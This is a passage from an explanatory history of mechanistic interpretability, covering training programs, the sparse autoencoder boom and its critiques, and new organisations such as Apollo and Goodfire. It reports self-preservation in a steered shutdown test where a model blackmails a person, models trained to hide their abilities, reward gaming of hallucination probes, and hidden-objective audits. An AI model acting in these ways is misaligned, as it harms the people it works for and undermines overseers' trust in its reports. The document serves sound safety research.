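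Teaching time alone can't explain the 14 interpretability projects. The 2023 course spent seven days on reinforcement learning, almost as long as on interpretability, yet at most two projects were on that topic. Participants rated the structure of the reinforcement learning chapter much lower than that of the interpretability chapter, and it didn't come with a list of 200 ideas for further work.

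The organiser of the 2023 course objected to using its projects as evidence that interpretability was drawing people away from other safety research. He said the projects were mainly meant to give people engineering skills and practice working in a group, and didn't have to be about safety. As he remembered it, the projects suggested at Redwood's second bootcamp had all been either mechanistic interpretability or unrelated to safety. He wrote that many ARENA participants chose interpretability because they had spent a lot of time around researchers doing interesting work on it. He had chosen it over a career in finance, not over another kind of safety research. He accepted that the course might have focused on it too much.

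The list of projects supports his point about the people nearby. Alexandre Variengien, who had worked on the indirect object circuit, mentored a project on how information moves through language models. Joseph Bloom helped mentor one on a network that solves mazes. The project on chatbots playing characters had two mentors. However, participants may have chosen a subject first and then looked for someone to advise them. The presence of researchers at ARENA's office also doesn't explain why so many people, often from other countries, signed up for Apart's interpretability hackathons.

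At MATS, one mentor, Nanda, had a large effect. He took 30 people into his training phase in the winter of 2023 to 2024 and kept 10 for the main program. Those 10 were 16 per cent of the cohort and more than a third of the scholars working on interpretability. Nanda's willingness to supervise far more people than most mentors was enough to produce this result, even if other subjects were just as attractive.

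Interpretability's popularity then produced more teachers. Bloom was a student on one ARENA course and an adviser on the next, and the organiser who defended the course later joined Nanda's MATS group. Having more teaching material early on could therefore lead to having more mentors, even if other subjects suited beginners equally well.

### Mathematics and intellectual appeal

Interpretability also suited people with degrees in mathematics or physics, who could use their linear algebra immediately. MATS's *Can Rager* describes a physics graduate who moved into the field through ARENA and AI Safety Camp. Mentors look for these skills too. The selection criteria in MATS's *Lee Sharkey* list a good grasp of relevant mathematics, possibly including advanced topics the field has not yet used much.

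The 2026 analysis of MATS applications gives some numbers. It uses logistic regression, which estimates how each skill changes the odds that a mentor will shortlist an applicant when the other measured skills stay the same. The coefficient for mathematics was 1.16 for interpretability. This means that an applicant whose mathematics score was one standard deviation higher had about

e^1.16 ≈ 3.2

times the odds of making a shortlist. Someone with a 5 per cent chance would then have a chance of about 14 per cent. For dangerous capability evaluations, the coefficient was −0.11, which would lower the same 5 per cent chance to about 4.5 per cent.

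The difference is large, but the estimate is uncertain because interpretability mentors shortlisted only 41 people. The analysis also misreports one of its results, describing mathematics as a strong disadvantage for control and oversight when the coefficient in its table is 0.15. Because it covers what mentors wanted in 2026, it can't explain why beginners chose interpretability in 2023. At most, it shows that people with mathematical backgrounds were right to expect an advantage.

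Enjoyment of the subject is harder to separate from good teaching. ARENA's recent courses allow a rough comparison, because interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations each get one week. Over two courses, in autumn 2025 and early 2026, 23 of 56 participants named interpretability as their favourite part, 14 chose reinforcement learning and 5 chose evaluations. The results varied a lot between the courses, and reinforcement learning was narrowly the favourite in autumn. ARENA considers interpretability arguably the most demanding part of the course, so participants may have enjoyed it partly because it was hard. Evaluations were much less popular even after they got their own week, which suggests that a lack of teaching was not the only reason.

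People seem to have preferred studying interpretability to using it as a tool. At two hackathons on spurious correlations (coincidences in training data that a model relies on), the organiser strongly encouraged participants to use interpretability methods, but none of them did.

### Jobs and the safety story

A small interpretability project gives a beginner something to show an employer, such as a graph, some code and a forum post. Many newcomers needed this. At the end of MATS's summer 2023 program, 75 per cent of scholars still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI alignment. Their worry was reasonable, since *MATS fellow selection* (2026) found that publication records were the most consistent signal in applications across several years.

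This explains why beginners wanted quick results, but not why the results had to be about interpretability. After the 2023 course, recruiters from OpenAI and Anthropic asked ARENA about promising participants in general. OpenAI hired one, who went to work on evaluations. There is no good comparison of how employers treated applicants with different kinds of first project.

The argument that interpretability could expose deception was also easy for beginners to repeat, and senior researchers took it seriously. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked which work would most reduce the risk of a catastrophe, six favoured mechanistic interpretability, four testing models from the outside, and four governance. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argued that interpretability was the only fairly reliable way to find out whether a model was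 deceiving people.

Ajeya Cotra, who then worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, thought outside tests could provide perhaps 85 per cent of what was needed, and she wanted more of the effort to go into them. Interpretability had made little progress by comparison, she said, but "people have in their hearts that it could get us to 100%". Two of the 17 experts argued against prioritising interpretability. The sample was not random and did not consist of beginners, but it does show that a newcomer who asked experienced people for advice in 2023 would have heard interpretability recommended slightly more often than anything else.

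At MATS, it was also useful to have a ready explanation of how one's research could make AI safer. Halfway through the summer 2023 program, every scholar had to submit a plan that named a danger from AI and explained how the research would reduce it. The grades on these plans helped decide who could stay for the extension. Scholars working on interpretability could draw on a long list of possible benefits that Nanda had already published.

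## The rush into sparse autoencoders, 2023 to 2025

From late 2023, newcomers to interpretability increasingly chose to work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). SAEs seemed to offer a way around superposition by producing a list of features that people could examine one at a time. Between October 2023 and June 2024, researchers scaled SAEs from a one-layer model to GPT-4. By March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had done much to improve SAEs, no longer prioritized basic research on them.

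### How the method works

Researchers train an SAE on the activations of a finished model, without changing the model. Let x be one activation, such as the residual stream at one token. The SAE turns x into a much longer list of numbers, f, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder matrix, W_enc, computes a score for each entry of f, and ReLU sets negative scores to zero. Each column of the decoder matrix, W_dec, is a direction in activation space. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its entry in f, plus a constant vector, b_dec. Researchers call the columns a dictionary and the entries of f features, although these features may not match the ones the model itself uses.

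Training adjusts the matrices and constants to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, a dictionary with more directions than x has dimensions could reconstruct x in infinitely many ways, most of them meaningless. The penalty favours solutions with few active features, which fits the superposition hypothesis. The columns of W_dec must have length 1 because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making f tiny and the columns long.

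Researchers would prefer to penalise the number of active features, known as L0. But a count stays the same when a strength changes slightly, so it gives the training process no hint about which way to adjust the weights. The sum of the strengths, known as L1, does give a hint, but it also penalises strong features for being strong. Suppose x consists of a single feature with a true strength of 2, and λ is 0.4. The loss is then

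(2 − f)² + 0.4f

The slope of the loss, −2(2 − f) + 0.4, is zero at f = 1.8. The loss there is 0.04 + 0.72 = 0.76, compared with 0.80 at the correct strength of 2, so the SAE learns 1.8 instead. In this simple case, it makes every feature too weak by λ/2, or 0.2. A feature of strength 2 loses 10 per cent, a feature of strength 0.5 falls to 0.3, and any feature of strength 0.2 or less disappears. Researchers call this error shrinkage.

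Three variants from 2024 avoid shrinkage by changing how the SAE determines which features are active. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) splits the encoder's work into two jobs with separate settings. A gate determines whether each feature is on, and another part of the encoder estimates its strength. The penalty applies only to the gate, so it doesn't pull the estimate below 2 in the example. Gated SAEs typically needed half as many active features as ordinary SAEs for a similar reconstruction, though each training step took up to 50 per cent more computing. Correcting the strengths in an ordinary SAE without changing its directions closed only a small part of the gap, so the gated version must also have learned better directions.

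*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced the JumpReLU SAE, which gives each feature a threshold, sets scores below it to zero and leaves higher scores unchanged. The penalty is λ for each active feature, however strong it is. In the example, keeping the feature at 2 adds 0.4 to the loss and dropping it adds 2² = 4, so the SAE keeps it at full strength. Because a count of active features provides no gradient for training, the researchers estimate how the *average* loss would change if the threshold moved, using the scores very close to it.

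TopK is the simplest of the three. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) kept the k highest scores, set the rest to zero and dropped the penalty. The researcher chooses k directly instead of searching for a λ that gives the right number of features. The drawback is that the SAE allows the same number of features for every token, whether the text is simple or complicated.

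### From artificial data to GPT-4

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge first tested the idea on synthetic data, in Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022). They drew random directions, twice as many as the space had dimensions, and built each data point by adding up a few of them. Some directions were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. They trained the SAE only on the sums, then found the decoder column most similar to each true direction.

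The SAE recovered almost all the true directions, even when its dictionary was up to eight times larger than necessary. This slightly surprised the three, who had thought the SAE might find some other set of directions that rebuilt the data equally well. Results on a small language model were much less clear, partly because nobody knew its true features. The three published anyway so that others could start work.

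Conjecture's code was private, so another group repeated the experiment and released its code publicly, as described in the forum post *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic had also reproduced the result.

Two papers in the autumn of 2023 showed that the method could find understandable features in real language models. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues worked mainly with the 70-million and 410-million-parameter Pythia models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). Since they had no list of true features, they measured how easy each feature was to describe. GPT-4 wrote a description of the feature from passages that activated it, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the feature's activity on other passages. They scored the feature by the correlation between its predicted and real activity.

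SAE features scored much higher on average than single entries of the residual stream, random directions and the directions found by two older statistical methods. The advantage was largest in the early layers and almost disappeared in the last one. Scores varied widely between individual features. One that GPT-4 described as responding to the letter W scored 0.55, while another, supposedly for "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11.

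The SAEs also lost information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of the smaller model with the SAE's reconstruction, perplexity rose from 25 to 40. The model became roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens instead of 25.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a much simpler model, with one layer and 512 neurons, in far more detail. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The Anthropic team trained SAEs on 8 billion activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 per cent of the training text but 81 per cent of the tokens that activated the feature. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. A second model, trained from a different random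 start, had a feature whose activity had a 0.91 correlation with that of the first model's Arabic feature.

The checks were careful, but the researchers had chosen features that were easy to test. They also reported finding no satisfactory metric for judging an SAE as a whole, and relied partly on reading features and deciding whether they made sense.

In May 2024 Anthropic scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found features that responded to the same idea in several languages and in pictures, although they had trained the SAEs only on text. The Golden Gate Bridge feature came from this work. Other features responded to deception, security flaws in code and biological weapons. The team warned against reading too much into these, since a model can have a feature for deception without deceiving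 anyone. Cunningham, who had written a hackathon project on explaining neurons a year earlier, was a co-author.

OpenAI's largest SAE followed in June, when Gao and colleagues trained one on GPT-4. Both companies had to deal with "dead" features, which never activate on a sample of 10 million tokens and so waste space:

| Model | Features in the SAE | Dead | Still in use (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
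| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

OpenAI's SAE had more working features than Anthropic's largest, though it was half the size. Gao and colleagues reduced the number of dead features, which never activate, by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and by training dead features to reconstruct what the other features missed.

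They also showed how much a standard quality score can flatter an SAE. The score, called "loss recovered", compares the model's loss L when it runs on the SAE's reconstructions with its loss when the activations are all set to zero:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_model) / (L_zero − L_model)

Zeroing the residual stream ruins the model's predictions, so L_zero is very high and almost any SAE looks good by comparison. For example, if the loss were 2 for the original model, 2.2 with the SAE's reconstructions and 12 with the residual stream zeroed, the score would be 98 per cent. OpenAI's SAE scored 98.2 per cent on GPT-4, but with its reconstructions GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

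A feature's name can also make it seem more specific than it is. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, praised the work but objected to naming features after the passages that activate them most. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, is usually active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had themselves reported that the feature responded weakly to other bridges and tourist attractions.

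### Why newcomers could join in

Cunningham and colleagues trained an SAE on a small model in less than an hour, using one data-centre graphics processor. People without that hardware could soon download trained SAEs, such as those in Gemma Scope, and load them with SAELens. Training the largest SAEs required a company's budget, but the important questions about the method also applied to small ones.

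New variants were also easy to invent. TopK, for example, replaces one function in the encoder and removes one term from the loss. A newcomer could make a similar change in an afternoon, train a dozen SAEs at different sparsity levels and plot the number of active features against reconstruction quality. If the new curve was better than the old one, the project had a result. Working out a circuit by hand was less certain to produce one, because there might be nothing tidy to find.

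A better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction accuracy did not necessarily help people understand the model better. In the study of gated SAEs, raters judged how interpretable 342 features were without knowing which kind of SAE each came from. The gated features scored slightly higher, but the difference could have been due to chance. JumpReLU features were also about as easy to interpret as those of rival variants.

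Some researchers looked for better ways to evaluate SAEs. Gao and colleagues checked whether their SAEs contained features for 61 known properties, such as the sentiment of a text. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) used models that play board games, where researchers can use the board position to list the features a good SAE should find. Both approaches depend on guessing correctly what the model represents, and people had already guessed wrong once with Othello.

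### Features with holes in them

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) at LASR Labs, one of the training programs for newcomers, found a flaw in SAE features. In *A is for Absorption*, they tested whether SAEs for Gemma 2 2B had features for the first letter of a word. One feature seemed to mean "starts with S". It had an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. But it did not activate on the word "short", even though the model could spell it.

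A separate feature for "short" supplied the information that the word starts with S. Its direction contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's did, but it was five times as active on this word, so it contributed a similar amount. When the researchers removed that part of its direction, the feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling answer. They called this *feature absorption*.

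This happens because SAEs are trained to keep few features active. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two perpendicular directions, each with a strength of 1. On the word "short", an SAE with one feature for each direction incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions can reconstruct the same activation with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. If the penalty instead counts active features, using the single feature halves it. The less interpretable solution therefore has the lower loss whenever one feature always implies another.

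To confirm this, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on artificial data with four features. It recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only alongside another. They also found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and none matched an ordinary linear probe at recognising first letters. Changing the size or sparsity of the SAE helped only partly.

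Bricken and colleagues had seen something similar in 2023. Their Arabic feature did not activate on the common prefix "al-", but a different Arabic feature did. They treated this mainly as features sharing a task. The later study showed why it matters for safety, since anyone using a feature with such gaps to detect deception will miss cases without knowing which ones.

In the interview with Wiblin, Nanda agreed that absorption can give SAEs nonsensical features such as "starts with E but isn't the word elephant", but he thought the problem could be solved with effort. The Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, tries to solve it by training small dictionaries inside larger ones and requiring each to rebuild the activation using only its own features. A general feature in the smallest dictionary then has to work even when a more specific one isn't available.

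### Random models and random seeds

In early 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* raised further doubts by applying SAEs to transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. SAE quality scores were broadly similar for random and trained models, across layers and model sizes. Automatic descriptions of features, one of the field's main sources of evidence, therefore could not show that an SAE had found something the model had learned.

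Even a random network gives different words different activations, so an SAE can pick up structure from the text, such as a feature for a particular word, and GPT-4 can describe that feature correctly. The result discredits the scores more than the features, because some earlier studies had also tested what features do. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues worried that their features might only reflect the training data, so they checked that removing one changed the model's predictions in a sensible way. A random model couldn't pass this test because its predictions aren't sensible to begin with.

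Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI then trained two SAEs on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Each SAE had about 131,000 features, and only around 30 per cent of the features appeared in both. An SAE's dictionary is therefore not a unique list of the model's features. Cunningham and colleagues had found a hint of this in 2023, when reconstruction improved smoothly as they allowed more active features, with no bend in the curve to indicate a correct number.

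Paulo and Belrose thought that a dictionary could still be a useful way to divide up activations, even if it wasn't the only one. That may be enough for someone exploring a model, but not for anyone who hopes to prove a model safe by checking every feature, an ambition Cunningham and colleagues had mentioned in their conclusion. Barez and colleagues still list instability across seeds among the method's main failures, along with dead features, duplicates and absorption.

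### Comparisons with simpler methods

By this time researchers were asking the more practical question of whether SAEs did any job better than the alternatives. AxBench, a benchmark from a Stanford group in January 2025, tested ways to steer Gemma 2 2B and 9B to bring a given concept into their answers while still following the user's instructions and writing fluently. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, averaging about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 2. SAE features averaged less than 0.2, worse even than steering vectors made from average activations, like the one in Nanda's exercise for beginners.

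The SAEs may have done badly partly because the benchmark chose features by their descriptions. Goel, Kauvar and Turner show how this can mislead in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026. When a model answered a question about the colour of grass, two of its features responded to "green" and had almost the same description. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature turned out to be about the colour codes that programmers use.

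Goel and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking features and asked which one in each group would change a model's answer. With the usual descriptions, its average score was 0.446, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The score improved to 0.355 when Claude was given information about which later features each one influenced. These features came from a successor to SAEs, but the same problem would affect any method that picks features by their labels. Better selection could therefore make SAE steering more effective, though prompting would still be easier.

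In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs improve probing. They trained classifiers on 113 datasets, using either ordinary activations or SAE features, and concentrated on difficult conditions: little data, few examples of one class, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. A probe built from a few meaningful features should have had an advantage under these conditions, because it has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent improvement. SAEs also seemed good at exposing faulty datasets and misleading correlations, but the researchers then found that simple methods could do this too.

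An earlier post by the same group had been more hopeful. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* called the new results "substantially more negative" and warned that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to usefulness. The warning was awkward for the field because newer SAE variants had mostly competed on reconstruction. The paper does not rule out that SAEs help with other tasks.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported how well probes detected harmful requests, including those disguised with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safety training. They trained the probes on some jailbreaks and tested them on new ones. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, and probes on SAE features did worse. Retraining the SAEs on chat conversations closed about half of the gap. The team announced that it would give basic SAE research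 lower priority, partly because parallel work had produced similar results.

Defenders of SAEs could fairly say that this test suited probes. Training a probe for harmful requests requires labelled examples and knowing in advance what to look for. SAEs require neither, so they should be most useful for discovering something unexpected. Anthropic had tested this by hiding an objective in a model and asking teams to find it, and teams with SAEs succeeded. But searching the training data for related passages also worked well in that exercise. The exercise therefore shows that SAEs can help with an open-ended investigation, but not that they are necessary for one.

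### "The tail end of a fad"

In his September 2025 guide for beginners, Nanda wrote that the field was at the "tail end of a fad" of incremental SAE research. He meant papers, including some of his own, that slightly improved the design, showed that SAEs could be applied to another task, or picked a task just to see how SAEs would do. He thought such papers had made sense when SAEs might still transform the field and researchers learned something new from each one.

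He made several exceptions. He still encouraged people to trace circuits with attribution graphs, try very different ways of learning a dictionary, and work on known flaws, as Matryoshka SAEs do. He also recommended ordinary SAEs as one tool in a larger project, especially for exploring strange behaviour that nobody yet knows how to describe. He objected to projects whose only motivation was to use an SAE.

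Some of the effort was clearly wasted. Linear probes were old and well known, and they needed little computing, so researchers could have compared them with SAEs on practical tasks in 2023. Instead, many competed for more than a year on reconstruction scores that nobody had shown to be connected to usefulness. The SAEs also took a lot of computing. Nanda told Wiblin that those for Gemma 2 alone had used about as much as GPT-3.

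But on the whole, the rush into sparse autoencoders looks like a normal search that ended when evidence against the method appeared. The method had worked on artificial data, then on small models and then on large ones, and each success made it reasonable to try the next step. The problems also emerged quickly. Chanin and colleagues described absorption four months after Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, and DeepMind published its negative results six months after that. Much of the negative evidence came from researchers who had good reason to want the method to succeed. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who had helped develop both gated and JumpReLU SAEs, co-wrote the two negative studies of probing.

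Newcomers wrote many of the incremental papers, but they also contributed to the absorption study, which came from a training program and relied on the same free software and public SAEs that had made the rush possible. The clearest waste was at the end, when newcomers kept producing small improvements after experienced researchers had begun to leave the topic. Someone learning from published papers sees what researchers found exciting a year earlier, and without a mentor has little way of knowing that they have since lost interest.

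### Sparse autoencoders in 2026

Researchers still propose new variants. *Tree SAE* (2026), for example, introduces a design meant to learn features in a hierarchy and measures absorption with the first-letter test that Chanin and colleagues devised. That test, which exposed a flaw in SAEs, is now one of the standard benchmarks for comparing new designs.

The main change is that SAEs are now one tool among several. Transcoders have replaced them for much circuit tracing, and crosscoders learn features that span several layers. Anthropic researchers use SAEs to investigate worrying behaviour. They take a conversation in which a model did something wrong, look for important active features, such as one for distress or for recognising a test, and then use those features to monitor other conversations.

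A short conversation can have thousands of feature activations, far too many to read, and many of them are about grammar or particular words. In the June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson averaged the residual stream over a whole turn of the conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. In one test, a chatbot said that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it was 95, when the right answer is 88. An ordinary SAE's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the new SAE's strongest feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

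An AI judge preferred the averaged features to the ordinary ones as a full description of a turn 77 per cent of the time. But averaging loses detail. When the judge had to pick the right turn out of ten using only the features, it succeeded 74 per cent of the time with the averaged features and 95 per cent with the ordinary ones, which often refer to specific words.

Goel and colleagues applied their method for telling similar features apart to a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has the chance to blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. Several of its features appeared to be about desperation, but most were connected to later features for discussing desperation. Only one had connections that suggested acting on it, and when the researchers strengthened that feature, the model blackmailed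 the person.

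## New organisations and companies, 2023 to 2025

Two of the few organisations that employed mechanistic interpretability researchers in 2022 began turning away from the field in 2023, just as the training programs were producing people who wanted to work in it. Redwood Research moved to AI control. Conjecture put most of its effort into "cognitive emulation", a plan to build AI systems that reason in steps people can follow.

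New organisations took their place. Donors funded some, investors funded others, and governments funded a few. The source of funding largely determined what each organisation had to deliver.

### Apollo Research

Part of Conjecture's team moved to Apollo Research, a London nonprofit. Seven people signed *Announcing Apollo Research* (Hobbhahn, Millidge and colleagues, 2023) in May 2023. Three of them, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, had written Conjecture's first report on sparse autoencoders. Millidge soon left Apollo on good terms.

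Apollo wanted to find out whether AI models deceive people. The founders expected that capable models would eventually fool any behavioural test, but thought interpretability was not yet good enough to use on the best models. They therefore set up one group to test behaviour and another to improve interpretability, and hoped to combine the two approaches later.

Open Philanthropy gave Apollo Research $1,535,480 in June 2023 (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*) and later another $2,178,700. In its Manifund appeal for donations, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, Apollo estimated that one more interpretability researcher would cost $150,000 to $250,000, including computing. If that is an annual cost, the first grant would have paid for six to ten people for a year.

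Apollo grew from 7 to 15 full-time staff in its first year, according to Apollo Research (2024). Its interpretability team published three papers in that time. One trained sparse autoencoders to preserve the model's output, not just reconstruct its activations. The other two introduced a new framework for breaking a network into parts and tested it, with mainly negative results. The team thought it should have made sure the method worked on toy models before moving to large ones.

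For its first six months, Apollo kept its interpretability work private because publishing might help people build more capable AI. Marius Hobbhahn, its chief executive, had co-written the 2023 article that recommended showing risky results to a few trusted people first. The lack of outside feedback was a bigger drawback than Apollo had expected, and it was unsure afterwards whether keeping the work private had been right. Apollo was one of the few teams to try the secrecy that some researchers wanted, although one team's experience can't show what harm publication would have done.

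### Breaking up the weights

By December 2024, Apollo Research wanted to become a centre for interpretability outside the big AI companies. In its *18-month update* (2024), Apollo complained that most work in the field followed directions those companies had chosen. It was looking for a large funder to support an independent group that would both improve interpretability methods and challenge them.

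Its own main idea was to break up a network's weights instead of its activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) published the method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* and called it attribution-based parameter decomposition. It treats all the weights as one long list, θ, and looks for components P₁, P₂ and so on that meet three conditions:

- Faithfulness: the components add up to θ.
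- Minimality: the network needs only a few of them for any one input.
- Simplicity: each component has low rank, which roughly means that its matrices act on few independent directions.

Dropping a condition allows useless answers. A single component equal to θ is faithful and minimal but explains nothing, and simplicity rules it out. Making every weight its own component satisfies simplicity, but the network then needs a huge number of components for each input, which violates minimality.

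In the interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (Filan, 2025), Sharkey says that during training, the researchers run the network with all the components and use gradients to estimate how much each one affected the output. Then they run it again with only the k most important components and adjust these so that the output matches the original network's.

The toy model of superposition shows what a good answer would look like. Its first step is h = Wx, where W has two rows and five columns, one column for each feature. W is the sum of five matrices that each keep one column and set the others to zero, and each of these has rank one. If only features 1 and 3 are present, then

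h = x₁w₁ + x₃w₃

where w₁ and w₃ are columns of W. The other three matrices contribute nothing to h. A sparse autoencoder trained on h might find the same directions, but it would not show which weights produced them. In a large network, that is most of what a researcher wants to know.

Apollo's interpretability group broke up, and work on the method continued elsewhere. By June 2025 Sharkey had left for Goodfire, a San Francisco company, which published the next version in *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*. He and Lucius Bushnaq, another of the method's inventors, have since mentored newcomers together, according to MATS's *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq*. Stefan Heimersheim went to the nonprofit FAR.AI and then, in 2026, to Google DeepMind, according to his FAR.AI profile. So Apollo did not become the home of the independent centre it had wanted, and Apollo's main line of interpretability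 research moved to a company whose investors include Anthropic.

Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a company legally meant to serve a public good as well as make a profit. Apollo Research (2026) said that a nonprofit could not keep up with growing demand for its safety work. It raised money from investors and reserved a board seat for a director with a special mandate to put the mission first. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) lists teams for scheming research (scheming means models secretly pursuing their own aims), monitoring and governance, but none for interpretability. Apollo's product, Watcher, blocks or records harmful actions by AI agents that write code.

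*Announcing Apollo Research* named auditing and interpretability tools as things the organisation might sell, but warned that trying to maximise profits from them would create "obvious perverse incentives". The founders preferred to rely on charitable or public funding. A year and a half later, Apollo's leaders were still spending much of their time raising it.

### Smaller nonprofits and public employers

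Transluce also began by studying the inside of models and then broadened its work. Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, and Sarah Schwettmann of MIT launched it in 2024, and one of its first releases was a system that automatically described the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. Transluce is still a nonprofit, and its main product is now Docent, a tool for analysing what AI agents do.

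Timaeus, a nonprofit that started in 2023, takes a more theoretical approach and studies how structure forms during training. Its founders, including Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet, drew on singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that relates the shape of a network's loss to what the network has learned. In an early result, Timaeus researchers used a measure of that shape to divide a small language model's training into stages, and induction heads formed during one of them.

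Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, and Paul Riechers, a physicist, founded Simplex in 2024. They had trained a transformer on sequences from a simple random process with hidden states. An ideal observer who saw the sequence so far could assign a probability to each hidden state, and these probabilities form a fractal when plotted. Shai, Riechers and their colleagues found the same fractal in the transformer by fitting a linear map from its residual stream to the probabilities. They knew beforehand which pattern to expect, which is seldom possible with ordinary text.

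Decode Research provides a public service instead of publishing papers. Johnny Lin and Joseph Bloom built the organisation around Neuronpedia, which is still growing in late 2026. The university group behind NDIF provides a similar service with public money. Its grant pays for engineers and computers that other researchers use.

The UK's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, needs methods for testing companies' models. Bloom, who had entered the field through ARENA, joined the institute to lead a team that examines models from the inside. In a 2025 exercise, one group trained some models to hide their abilities and another tried to identify which ones. Probes looked more promising than tests of behaviour alone, but the second group still could not reliably tell which models were hiding abilities.

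### Goodfire

Goodfire is the largest attempt so far to build a business on interpretability. Eric Ho and Dan Balsam, who had worked at start-ups, founded it in 2024 with Tom McGrath. According to the investor-run site Contrary Research, McGrath had co-founded DeepMind's interpretability team and left Google in March 2024 to make the subject "useful".

The company raised money quickly:

| Date | Lead investor | Amount |
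|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Lightspeed | $7 million |
| April 2025 | Menlo Ventures | $50 million |
| February 2026 | B Capital | $150 million |

Goodfire raised $207 million in three funding rounds, more than 50 times the combined value of the two Open Philanthropy grants to Apollo. The first was a $7 million seed round (*Goodfire raises $7M seed*, Deng, 2024). Anthropic joined the second, a $50 million Series A (*Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*). The third raised $150 million and valued the company at $1.25 billion (*Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*).

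Goodfire's first main product, Ember, let customers find features in an open-weight model and turn them up or down. It launched in December 2024, a month before AxBench found prompting more effective than this kind of steering, which probably made Ember harder to sell. By 2026 Goodfire offered a broader "model design environment" for examining models and training data, changing a model's behaviour and monitoring it in use. Its staff work closely with a few customers and partners, including Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research centre.

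Goodfire's clearest published application concerns hallucinations, the false statements that language models invent. Reinforcement learning normally needs a person or another model to grade each answer. Goodfire instead used probes on the model's activations to estimate when it was making something up, and based the reward on those estimates. The company reports that this halved hallucinations.

If the model had invented 20 of every 100 claims before, it would now invent 10. That is a useful gain, but a model trained this way can get its reward either because it stops inventing claims or because its activations change so that the probe no longer detects the invented ones. The probe's readings would improve in both cases, so someone has to check the claims against outside facts to find out which happened.

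Interpretability has also been used to look for faults in training data and for new scientific knowledge. In September 2026 the nonprofit Ai2 described how Goodfire had used its open models and data to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, then tested fixes that kept the wider benefits of training. With the company Prima Mente, Goodfire also examined a model trained on chemical marks on DNA and identified a new class of possible signs of Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire calls this the first major finding in natural science to come from reverse-engineering such a model. The signs' value to doctors will depend on how well they predict the disease in new patients.

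In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to work out why its AI had caused security breaches, Sam Altman and other leaders spoke to Goodfire several times. They explored buying it for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays the report that Goodfire declined because it thought it could do more good, or at least be worth more, on its own.

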